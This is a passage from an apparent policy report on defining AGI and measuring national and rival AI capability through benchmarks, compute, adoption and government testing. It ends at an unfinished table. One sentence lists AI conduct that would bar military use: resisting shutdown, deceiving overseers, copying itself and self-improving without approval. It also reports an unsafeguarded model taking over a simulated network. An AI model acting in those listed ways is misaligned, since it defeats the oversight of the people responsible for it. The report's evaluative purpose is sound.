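Even a published definition might not help the Steering Committee much. Section 1535 takes its definition of "artificial intelligence" from the defence act for fiscal year 2019, so a change to title 15 would not by itself change the committee's task. The order may still affect the wording of the committee's report, which is not a statute. The committee may have to call ordinary AI "super intelligence" while answering questions from Congress about AGI, so it would help to explain both terms on the report's first page.

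### Levels of AGI

Researchers have tried harder than legislators to make the term measurable. Harrigan's tiers resemble those in *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind. The paper bases its levels on those for driving automation, which let engineers discuss partly self-driving cars without arguing over whether a car really drives itself.

The scheme has two dimensions. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard. Morris and colleagues judged systems by what they can do, regardless of how they work. They did not require a system to have a body, but they did count "metacognitive" tasks such as learning a new skill.

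*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, sets out the upper levels. A "Competent" system (level 2) performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" (level 3) at the 90th, and a "Virtuoso" (level 4) at the 99th. A "Superhuman" system (level 5) outperforms everyone. Level 1, "Emerging", is roughly the standard of an unskilled person, and level 0 is no AI. Each level has a narrow and a general version. AlphaGo, which plays only the board game Go, is Virtuoso Narrow AI. A system must reach a level's standard on most tasks to earn the general version, so general systems of about 2024 were only Emerging AGI.

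The comparison with *skilled* adults improves on Rounds's wording, since testers then know to compare a model's translations with those of people who can translate. But the definition still includes "most tasks", and the result can depend heavily on what "most" means. Suppose testers choose ten tasks and find that a model is at or above the 90th percentile on seven and below the median on three. If "most" means more than half, the model is Expert AGI, which is level 3. If it means at least eight in ten, the same model does not even qualify as Competent and is rated level 1.

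*Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises a related criticism from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, that Morris and colleagues divided performance finely but divided generality only into narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel proposed five levels of generality, based on how many tasks a system has mastered and how varied those tasks are. These levels would help an assessor describe a system that does thirty kinds of office work well and others badly.

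A bigger difficulty is the lack of data. To place a model on the levels, someone must test a representative sample of skilled adults on the same tasks, which is slow and expensive. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the levels, concludes that existing measures do not cover the full breadth of human cognition or compare AI robustly with people. Three years after Morris and colleagues published their scheme, the necessary data were still largely missing.

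### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) offers a more concrete definition: an AI counts as AGI once it has at least "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The paper specifies what that involves using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which classifies human mental abilities. Psychologists developed the theory over decades using factor analysis, a statistical method that finds which tests the same people tend to do well on.

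Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities from this map and gave each 10 points out of 100. They divided each ability into smaller ones and adapted tests that psychologists use on people. A score of 100% means AGI. They published results for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Ability | Example of what a system must do | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
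| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Keep track of a list while changing it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Produce ideas quickly, without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
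| Visual processing | Spot what is odd in a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech, keep a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | React, read and compare quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The profile of scores is more informative than the total. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics but none for storing new memories, which a new employee does on the first day. The last few points may take longer to gain than all the others, or hardly any time, so an official who read only "57%" might wrongly conclude that AGI was a little over halfway there.

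Adding up the points also lets strength in one ability compensate for weakness in another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a measure that gives more credit for balanced abilities. The overall score can depend heavily on which average is used. A geometric mean, for example, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 an overall score of zero because it scored zero for memory storage.

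The weights are also odd for a government's purposes. Planning is worth one point in a hundred, as is judging musical notes. Hendrycks and colleagues did not intend the score to predict automation, because they were measuring the human mind and left economic effects to other work. They also left out physical skills, so an army would have to assess separately whether an AI could repair a truck. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts six physical or sensory domains in the underlying theory that the score excludes.

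*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of AGI definitions, finds that the human theory is a good anchor for the scheme because the scheme's proponents cannot revise the theory to suit themselves. But they still chose the weights, the rule for combining scores and the conditions for testing memory. A tester who lets a model keep notes between sessions may get a quite different memory score from one who does not. The audit infers from the scheme's structure that a system need not act on its own to count as AGI, but notes that the definition does not specify whether answering well when prompted is enough.

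There seem to be no published scores for later models. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November 2026, still relies on the 2025 table. Hendrycks and colleagues designed the tests for anyone to carry out by hand, so a government could produce a current score itself.

### One model, four verdicts

GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, shows how much the choice matters.

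The model very probably counts as advanced AI under Moolenaar's wording. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) that it took over a hardened, simulated company network unaided in every completed run. The institute had switched off the model's safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the model extra access at the start. Even so, this looks like expert performance in cyber offence, which is on Moolenaar's list.

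Rounds's definition doesn't clearly settle whether the model qualifies. Those who think it does would cite the long software tasks that the best models now finish, and their record in mathematics and science. Sceptics would cite AI's weaker results on open-ended work. Both could be right about the evidence and disagree only about which tasks make up "most".

Harrigan's definition requires expert performance in many domains, and the public evidence does not cover all the ones he lists. If "including" means a system must reach expert level in every listed domain, failing in just one, such as persuasion, would rule it out. If the domains are only examples, the system may already qualify. Testers would also need a version of the system without safeguards to find out what it could do in biology or chemistry.

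Astra probably does not qualify as AGI on the scale that Hendrycks and colleagues devised, which requires a score of 100%. They give four points for recalling facts without inventing any. The testing firm Artificial Analysis, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), found that Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. Losing any point would keep Astra below 100%, so a tester could reach this verdict without completing the other tests.

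| Definition | Does GPT-6.2 Astra qualify? | What could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Moolenaar: expert level in a key skill | Very probably | A harder test with active defenders |
| Rounds: most cognitive tasks | Disputed | An agreed list of tasks |
| Harrigan: expert level in many domains | Not established | Tests in every listed domain |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: 100% on ten abilities | Probably not | Full marks, including for accurate recall |

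An official who wanted emergency powers could choose Moolenaar's wording, and one who wanted to reassure the public could choose the ten-ability score, both without misstating any test results. The assessors should therefore fix their definition before they see the results.

### Whether AGI is an event at all

Some critics would draw a stronger conclusion from the four verdicts, that a government waiting for AGI, or rushing to reach it first, is watching for the wrong thing. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that no level of capability triggers sudden effects. In their view, the effects of AI arrive as people build products, reorganise their work and write rules, which takes time however capable the models become. Seismologists can detect a nuclear test from another continent, but nobody can name a comparable signal for AGI.

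In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues similarly argue that the term creates an illusion of consensus, because people who say they are working towards AGI may have quite different goals. One definition they collected asks for resourcefulness and reliability comparable to a human's, while another requires AI to beat the smartest people at all cognitive skills. They also object to treating the choice of definition as neutral, since whoever decides which tasks count is deciding what is worth doing. They would prefer researchers to pursue several specific goals and to involve more people in choosing them.

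These arguments are persuasive against the idea that AGI will arrive on a particular day, but less so as a reason not to prepare, because gradual progress can still take a country past points where its defences no longer work. Some effects also do not depend on wide adoption. A hospital must retrain its staff before AI changes how it treats patients, but a criminal group with one capable model could attack the hospital within a week. The Steering Committee cannot follow the advice to drop the term, because Congress wrote it into the law.

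### Tiers of specific abilities

A government can list the abilities that would change what it does, instead of asking whether a system is AGI. Harrigan's instruction on tiers points this way, since he wanted the definitions to emphasise the capabilities with the greatest effect on national security. Foushee went further and listed conduct that would bar the Pentagon from using an advanced system, including resisting shutdown, deceiving the people in charge of it, copying itself without permission, and substantially improving its own capabilities without approval for each improvement.

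Dividing AGI into tiers does not make it easier to measure if the tiers are defined in general terms. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay that argues against building AGI, separates partial AGI, which does most tasks at expert level with limited autonomy, from full AGI, which independently does roughly all intellectual tasks at or above that level. The distinction is sensible, but officials would still disagree about what counts as "most" tasks, and also about what counts as "roughly all".

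Specific tiers work better because two teams testing the same model would usually agree on whether it had reached one, and an agency could decide in advance what would follow. For example, an agency could say that a model reaches the upper cyber tier if it takes over a specified test network, unaided, in at least half of 20 attempts. Tiers can also cover useful abilities. A health ministry might test whether a model's diagnoses are at least as accurate as those of the ministry's own doctors on a fixed set of past cases.

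This answers much of the objection, but not all of it. The AI Security Institute's result needed three qualifications (no safeguards, no defenders and extra access), so people can still disagree about what passing even a specific test means outside the laboratory. Officials must still choose the cut-off, and "half of 20 attempts" is as arbitrary as "most tasks", but it is explicit enough that everyone can see the choice and propose another.

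A list can also miss dangers, because officials can write tests only for the ones they have thought of. General ability is worrying because a general system may do things nobody listed. Some dangers also come from combinations of abilities. A model with moderate skill in biology and moderate autonomy might fall below both thresholds and still be able to run a dangerous project from start to finish. A broad measure, such as the ten-ability profile, is useful as a warning that a model has become more capable in ways the specific tests do not cover.

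Narayanan and Kapoor's point about adoption largely holds for useful abilities. A model's score on past cases is little help in predicting when hospitals will change how they work, so a ministry would need to measure use separately. Tiers are therefore a better guide to when a government must protect itself than to when its economy will change.

The Steering Committee could reasonably combine these approaches. It could keep Rounds's broad wording to describe its subject, publish a profile of abilities to show general progress, and tie its recommendations to specific tiers. It would have to disclose the choices that *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* identifies, such as the weights and the conditions for testing memory. Whenever it revised a tier, it should retest a few older models under the new rules so that Congress could tell progress in AI from a change in the definition.

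## Measuring a country's own technological position

Governments have difficulty measuring even their own country's position, because companies hold most of the relevant information and every available measure covers only part of that position. This should still be the easiest part of the assessment, since it requires no spying.

### Model performance and the Epoch Capabilities Index

The most direct measure is how well the country's best models do on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark stops being useful once all the leading models get nearly full marks, and models released years apart have often been tested on different benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, addresses both problems with the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index combines results from 41 benchmarks into one scale.

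The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The score that a model should get on a benchmark is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−α(C − D)</sup>)

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how fast the score changes on either side of that point. In Epoch's example, ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. A model at 140 should score 25%, and one at 150 should score 72%. By the same formula, models at 165 and 174 should both score more than 98%, so telling them apart requires harder benchmarks.

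Epoch estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from benchmark results alone. It then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

| Release | Model | Score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126 | 121–130 |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 137 | 133–138 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150 | Fixed |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162 | 159–166 |
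| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | |

The last figure is the current record, which also appears on Globaia's dashboard. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it a week later. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Models without this ability had improved by 6 points a year. Epoch AI's earlier *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* dated the speed-up to April 2024, with rates of about 8 points a year before it and 15 after, so the speed-up seems more certain than its date. Epoch's trend, fitted to record-setting models up to June 2026, implied a best score of about 168 in mid-November, with a 90% range of 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 scored at the top of that range.

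The index has weaknesses as a measure of national strength. A ten-point gain at 130 may not be the same increase in ability as a ten-point gain at 160, because the spacing depends on the statistical model. *General capability*, a critique of such scales, compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 is not really the same increase as the step from 115 to 130. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* objects to using a single axis, since some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI, and tries four separate skills instead. Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind set out the index's method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Google DeepMind funded. Epoch AI calls that work "just an early attempt".

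High scores also do not guarantee useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported that Epoch gave six models, including the two at the top of the index, some of its own staff's tasks, and that none met the standard it expects of an employee. A government could copy this test cheaply by giving models fifty jobs its ministries have already finished and asking the officials who did them to mark the attempts without knowing which model made each one.

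An assessor must also decide which country to credit with a model. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and an American owner, so Britain's claim to a leading laboratory depends on whether the assessor goes by headquarters or ownership.

### Compute and chips

Installed compute shows how much AI a country can train and run. According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), Epoch estimated in late October 2026 that the United States had acquired 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022, and 78% of the new capacity in the first half of 2026. China had about 10% of the computing power but 18% of the chips, because it relies more on weaker ones. Counting chips would therefore make its share look nearly twice as large. If these figures cover similar periods, all other countries together have between 12% and 18% of the computing power.

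Epoch worked mainly from customs records, which are useful because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. This is probably better than adding up announcements, but customs forms list a chip's declared destination, which may not be where it ends up. They also don't show who rents the chip, and a Chinese company can train a model on rented chips in Malaysia.

Counting data centres is less reliable. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reported that the more than 60 giant sites on Epoch's list, some still under construction, represented capacity equal to about 12 million Nvidia H100 chips, or about 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. An official who counted only those sites would miss most of the total.

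Even an accurate total can mislead, because chips differ in what they do well. Inference, or running a trained model, depends on memory and connections as well as arithmetic. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown much faster than its raw computing power, which grew 2.6 times. A country that bought older chips cheaply might have a high total and still be unable to run many agents at once.

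Chip supply is a guide to next year's compute. The total computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Josh You in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. At that rate, a country that stopped buying chips would soon fall behind, even if all its existing machines still worked. Sales figures can also hide a country's dependence on others. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, but the chips are packaged in Taiwan, so the United States could lose its supply even if it kept all its designers. Separate study is needed to determine whether a country will be limited first by chips or by electricity.

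### People, money and use

Researchers are harder to count than chips. A government can count AI graduates to see whether its universities are training enough people, but many graduates emigrate, and a few hundred specialists may matter more to a frontier laboratory than tens of thousands of competent engineers. A better measure would track where people with experience of training large models work now and where they worked a year ago, though this is becoming somewhat less useful as AI takes over more of the research.

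Figures for private investment are easy to find but go out of date quickly. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023, and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Investment also measures spending rather than results, and a country can spend a great deal on laboratories that never catch up.

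Adoption is how much people and organisations actually use AI, and estimates of it depend heavily on what a survey asks. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) cited Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of American businesses used AI. A government would learn nothing from comparing its adoption rate with another country's if the two surveys had asked different questions. Moolenaar's amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives would have required the Pentagon to compare adoption with that of other nations, and also to list the internal processes that advanced AI was most likely to change. The list might well be more useful, since using a chatbot frequently for emails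 does little for a country's defences.

The last measure is the state's own ability to test models. Budgets and staff numbers give a rough idea, but a drill would show more. Officials could give their testing team a model released that morning and record how many days pass before a minister has a reliable answer about, say, its hacking ability. If that takes four months, the laboratories may already have replaced the model. Officials would still learn only about the dangers for which the team has tests.

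### Models the government cannot see

All the public scores describe models that companies have chosen to show. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable, the company's strongest public model, has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while the less restricted Mythos is available only to organisations that apply. The leading laboratories also have stronger models that they have not released at all.

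If progress continues at Epoch's trend of 14 points a year, a model that a laboratory keeps to itself for three months will be roughly 3.5 points ahead of the best public one. That gap is within the margin of error for many scores. A year's delay would hide 14 points, more than the difference between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5. The domestic estimate therefore needs two figures, one for the best public model and another, probably classified, for the best model that exists.

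Governments usually get the second figure through testing agreements, like those that Britain's AI Security Institute relies on. The testers learn what one version of a model could do with their tools in the time they had, but not whether the company has a better model, how much compute its next one will use, or whether customers will receive exactly the same version. The company also decides what to submit and when, unless the agreement fixes this in advance.

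Reporting laws apply even to companies that would rather not cooperate, but most of the reports concern safety. California already requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York will require reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). An incident report might reveal an ability nobody knew about, though only after something had gone wrong. To measure its position, a government would need each company to report its best internal results on an agreed set of tests.

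The tests have to be agreed because companies measure their models in different ways. Anthropic keeps an internal version of the Epoch index, built mostly on private benchmarks, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, according to *Epoch AI*, an online profile of the organisation of that name. If three laboratories each sent the government a score from their own internal index, officials could not tell which was ahead.

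Government staff placed inside a laboratory can learn things that no reporting form would cover, such as which experiments failed, how much work the AI itself is doing, and whether the researchers are surprised by their own results. Harrigan's 90-day placements would have offered some of this. But an official at one company sees only that company, and may hope to work there later. Such visitors are also limited in what they can publish. According to seldon.report's *11 November 2026* (2026), the evaluator METR had unusual access to Anthropic's data for part of 2026, but the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A government could insist that officials with security clearance read the full version, and I expect most of the value of access to come from that.

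Without that right, it would know little more than the public does.

### An early American self-assessment

Nearly two years have passed since the January 2025 AGI memo in the Special Competitive Studies Project's *Memos to the President*, long enough to judge which of its indicators for comparing the United States with China were useful.

Its main judgement on technology, that American frontier models led "for now", has held up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic built all 13 of the models that set records on Epoch's index between September 2024 and June 2026. As a warning sign, the think tank noted reports that V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4o. This was less sound, because GPT-4o was the wrong American model to compare with V3. Epoch's scores do put V3 ahead, at 133 against 129, although the margins of error overlap. But OpenAI had released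 a much stronger model, o1, nine days before V3 appeared, and o1 scored 143.

The think tank considered China's ambitions better organised, partly because two Beijing institutes were openly pursuing AGI while the United States had no named national programme. Epoch's list of scored models up to August 2026 includes none from either institute. Declared goals are easy to collect, but in this case they predicted poorly who would build the leading systems.

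On infrastructure, it credited the United States with better chips and data centres, while China generated about twice as much electricity and had more than three million 5G base stations. America's share of new computing power has since risen to 78%, so its advantage in chips mattered more over this period than China's in electricity. That could change if power becomes scarce. The base stations look irrelevant because they help people use AI on their phones but do little for training it.

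The think tank's prediction that "the next level of AGI" would arrive in 2025 is impossible to check. It cited the levels that Morris and colleagues devised, but the data needed to place a model on them are still largely missing. Many of the figures were old when the president's staff received them. The investment data were from 2023, the electricity data from 2022, and a source for the American share of giant data centres from 2021. Because the field moves so fast, an assessment should print the date of each figure next to it.

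### A country without a leading laboratory

Most governments need to know whether they can get the best AI systems, what would happen if the supply stopped, and whether their people are using AI well. Knowing their exact place in a table of frontier models would help them less, because most would be far down it. The European Union is a good example because it has money, researchers and one well-known developer, Mistral of Paris, but no laboratory at the frontier.

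Mistral Medium 3.5, from April 2026, scored about 143 on Epoch's index. The best American model had reached that level in December 2024, 16 months earlier. If Mistral's true score is at the top of its margin of error, the gap is about a year. The estimate needs updating, because Mistral has since released a much larger model, Large 4, which is not in those data. On this estimate, if Europe lost access to American models, it might have to rely on a model a year or more behind them, or on Chinese models whose weights anyone can download.

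Such a loss is quite possible, and it can result from decisions made abroad. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 because of American export controls, then brought it back with stricter filters that could send even legitimate programming requests to a weaker model, according to AInauten's *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks*. In November 2026 Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia while it worked out how to comply with new American rules, according to a Financial Times story in seldon.report's *26 November 2026* (2026). Banks had already withheld about $500 million in credit from a planned deal in Singapore.

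European officials could measure their dependence on American AI models one service at a time. For a hospital network that uses an American model to read scans, they would record who owns the model, where it runs, which substitute is available, how accurate the substitute is on the hospital's past cases, and how long the switch would take. They should then test the switch on a quiet weekend, because a replacement promised within a day may take longer. A service that can change models in an afternoon with little loss of accuracy is much less vulnerable than one that would close for a month, even if both rely on the same American company today.

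The EU's special envoy for industrial AI has proposed a more ambitious goal, raising Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15% by 2030, according to EUbusiness's *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (November 2026). Emberson calculated in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that world capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. If that continued for four years, Europe would need nearly 120 times its present capacity just to keep the same share. If its share is now 5%, it would need more than 350 times its present capacity to reach 15%. If world capacity grew by a factor of only 2.5 a year, reaching 15% would take nearly 120 times Europe's present capacity.

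The target also doesn't specify who must own the compute. If American companies' data centres in Europe count, Europe could reach 15% and still depend on decisions made by those companies or the US government. Counting only European-owned machines would make the target far harder to meet but a better measure of independence. For many public services, a modest reserve of compute under European control, with tested substitutes ready to run on it, would probably be more useful than a large share of the world total. Europe would need the larger share if it wanted to train frontier models itself.

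### How weights change a ranking

Ministers like a single rank, and analysts can produce one by scoring each measure out of 100, multiplying each score by a weight and adding up the results. The table uses illustrative numbers for three invented countries. Country A has the leading laboratories, Country B uses and tests AI well but builds little, and Country C is average at most things.

| Measure | Country A | Country B | Country C | Builder's weight | User's weight |
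|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model performance | 90 | 40 | 60 | 35% | 10% |
| Compute | 90 | 30 | 60 | 35% | 10% |
| Researchers | 60 | 70 | 60 | 10% | 10% |
| Adoption | 40 | 85 | 60 | 10% | 40% |
| State testing | 30 | 90 | 50 | 10% | 30% |
| **Total, builder's weights** | **76** | **49** | **59** | | |
| **Total, equal weights** | **62** | **63** | **58** | | |
| **Total, user's weights** | **49** | **75** | **57** | | |

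Country A ranks first with the builder's weights and last with the user's, even though its scores are the same. Equal weights, which look neutral, put B ahead by only one point, and a small error in the adoption survey could reverse that lead.

The conversion to scores out of 100 can matter as much as the weights. A country with a tenth of the leader's compute gets 10 points if analysts score it in direct proportion, but 67 if they use a logarithmic scale on which a thousandth of the leader's compute earns zero. Either choice is defensible, since proportional scores reflect how much work the machines can do and logarithmic scores reflect how many tenfold steps separate the country from the leader.

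A government should therefore choose its weights according to the decision it faces. A defence ministry worried about falling behind in building AGI has reason to use something like the builder's weights, but a health ministry has little use for them. If a minister wants a single ranking for the whole country, analysts can give the range of its ranks under several reasonable sets of weights. Country A's would be "first to third".

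## Assessing what rivals can do

Officials can ask their own country's companies for test results, but they have to infer a rival's position from what it releases, publishes, buys and builds. In the American debate, the rival is nearly always China. Although Section 1535 refers to adversaries in general, the legislators who have written detailed questions ask mostly about China.

### The questions legislators have asked

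The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026) reproduces a letter that Banks, a Republican from Indiana, sent to Secretary Hegseth on 3 March 2026. Banks suggested six areas for the Steering Committee to study, starting with the size of the gap between U.S. and Chinese AI. He asked for the Pentagon's current estimate of the gap in both model performance and total training compute. He also asked how well the department could predict what Chinese models would be able to do before their release, and what information would make its estimates more precise. These last questions are especially useful because the department could record a prediction before each Chinese release and soon learn how accurate its predictions were.

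Banks asked which Chinese scientists and policymakers shape the discussion of advanced AI, and how they see the opportunities and risks of AGI. He also asked about recursive improvement, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. He wanted to know whether it could give one side a lasting lead, whether Chinese leaders were aiming for it, and how the United States would know if they were close. He asked how likely the Pentagon was to notice China developing advanced AI in a secret data centre, which signs it should track (power, cooling, chip flows and the layout of buildings), and how China might hide those signs. His other two areas were the security practices of Chinese developers and the ways China might sabotage American ones.

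Moolenaar's amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives would have required its proposed office to name more organisations, people and sites: China's leading AI organisations, the researchers most essential to them, and the particular data centres and energy sources they depend on, including planned ones. The office would have studied how to detect and disrupt Chinese work on advanced AI, and how China obtains chips and research findings from abroad. It would also have reported on the Communist Party's attitudes to AI risk and on Chinese efforts to prevent loss of control.

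A list of names and places is easier to act on than a general estimate, but it could also serve as a list of targets. If Beijing learned that the Pentagon was ranking ways to disrupt its projects, it would have a good reason to hide them.

Harrigan's amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives would have added a classified database of Chinese military AI programmes, their staff and suppliers, and the dates when analysts expected them to reach particular capabilities. A database of military programmes would omit much of what matters for AGI, because the Chinese models closest to the frontier come from companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai.

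### What the evidence can show

The best evidence of what a rival's AI can do is usually a test of the model itself. Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, so a foreign government can download a model and test it on its own machines. But testers can examine only the models a company releases, and the company may have weakened them. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which cut its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). The company could therefore build a more dangerous model than the one it published. Foreign governments may also lose access to these models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, noted that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign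 access to its most advanced models.

Technical papers can reveal methods that a test cannot. DeepSeek's December 2024 paper on its V3 model described the model's design and put the cost of training at about $5.6 million. DeepSeek stated that this figure excluded earlier research and experiments, but many readers took it as the price of catching up with the United States. Counting papers is less informative than reading them. China leads the world in AI publications, but the United States produced 50 notable models to China's 30, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), which summarises Stanford University's AI Index.

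Chip imports are only a rough guide to a rival's computing power, since customs records leave out smuggled and rented chips. They also don't measure how well engineers use the chips they have. An analyst who knew only that China had about a tenth of the world's AI computing power might well have expected its models to be further behind than they are.

Satellites can photograph data centres under construction, along with their cooling equipment and electrical substations, and analysts can estimate computing capacity from the power supply. Large sites are hard to hide, so satellite monitoring is probably the best protection against a huge secret project. But a photograph does not show whether the machines inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions, and a developer could spread the work over several ordinary commercial sites.

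Job advertisements and researchers' career histories may reveal a project before it has produced anything. An agency using them is most likely to go wrong by tracking the wrong people. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent*, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston (2025) found that more than half of the DeepSeek researchers they traced had never left China to study or work, so an agency that looked only for scientists returning from American laboratories would have missed most of them.

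Official statements are the easiest evidence to collect, but they are also the hardest to interpret because officials speak to impress voters, investors, superiors or foreign governments. Statements are more useful when funding or chips follow them. If a ministry announces an AGI programme and no laboratory receives more computing power in the next year, the announcement was probably mostly for show.

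### An early attempt to monitor China's routes to general AI

In 2022, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tried to set up regular monitoring of China's progress in AI. In *China's Advanced AI Research*, William Hannas, Huey-Meei Chang and colleagues used open sources to identify 30 Chinese institutions whose work bore on general AI. This work included machine learning, brain-inspired AI and brain-computer interfaces. They also described a pilot programme to track China's progress and issue timely alerts.

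A list of institutions made in 2022 could not have included DeepSeek or Moonshot, which were both founded in 2023. Watching universities would have given some warning of Z.ai, which researchers from Tsinghua University founded in 2019. A list of institutions goes out of date even faster than a list of models, so monitors need a rule for adding newcomers, such as including any company that buys a certain number of chips or publishes a model that scores above a certain level.

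Language models have also done more to bring China close to the frontier than the brain-inspired work that CSET thought worth watching. But the wider search was still reasonable. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (2025), by Hannas and colleagues, argues that China invests in language models but also pursues other routes to general AI, while Western companies have concentrated more heavily on one. If progress in language models stalled, the institutions on the 2022 list would matter much more, and anyone monitoring only benchmark scores would notice them late.

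### Government tests of Chinese models

The American government tests foreign models mainly through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the standards agency NIST that succeeded the AI Safety Institute. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. The commerce secretary presented this as proof of American dominance. This political use does not make the measurements wrong, but it is a reason to check the data tables before relying on the press release.

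CAISI's estimate that American models led by about eight months comes from its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI (2026) tested the model on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and gave each field equal weight. Its statistical method resembles the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index but is simpler. Under this method, a model's chance of solving a task depends only on the difference between the model's capability and the task's difficulty.

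On CAISI's scale, a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800, each plus or minus 28. The 460-point gap gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times V4's odds, so on a task that V4 would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

The gap depended heavily on the subject. In mathematics, V4 scored 96% or 97% on all three tests, close to GPT-5.5's 96% to 100%. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI, which had fixed its set of tests before seeing the results, found V4 closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek's reported results could all be accurate, because a company can choose tests on which its model does well.

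Even careful testers have to make choices that change the result. For the mathematics questions in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI used the Chinese company's own prompt, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, but was only four months behind in hacking ability.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 paper from Britain's AI Security Institute, put open-weight models, which anyone can download, four to seven months behind closed American models at hacking. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, came closer to the closed models on short tasks than on long attacks against a simulated network. The testers could not tell whether it stopped because it lacked hacking skill or because it was poor at keeping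 a long plan going.

| Chinese model | Release | Tester and subject | Comparable American model | Lag |
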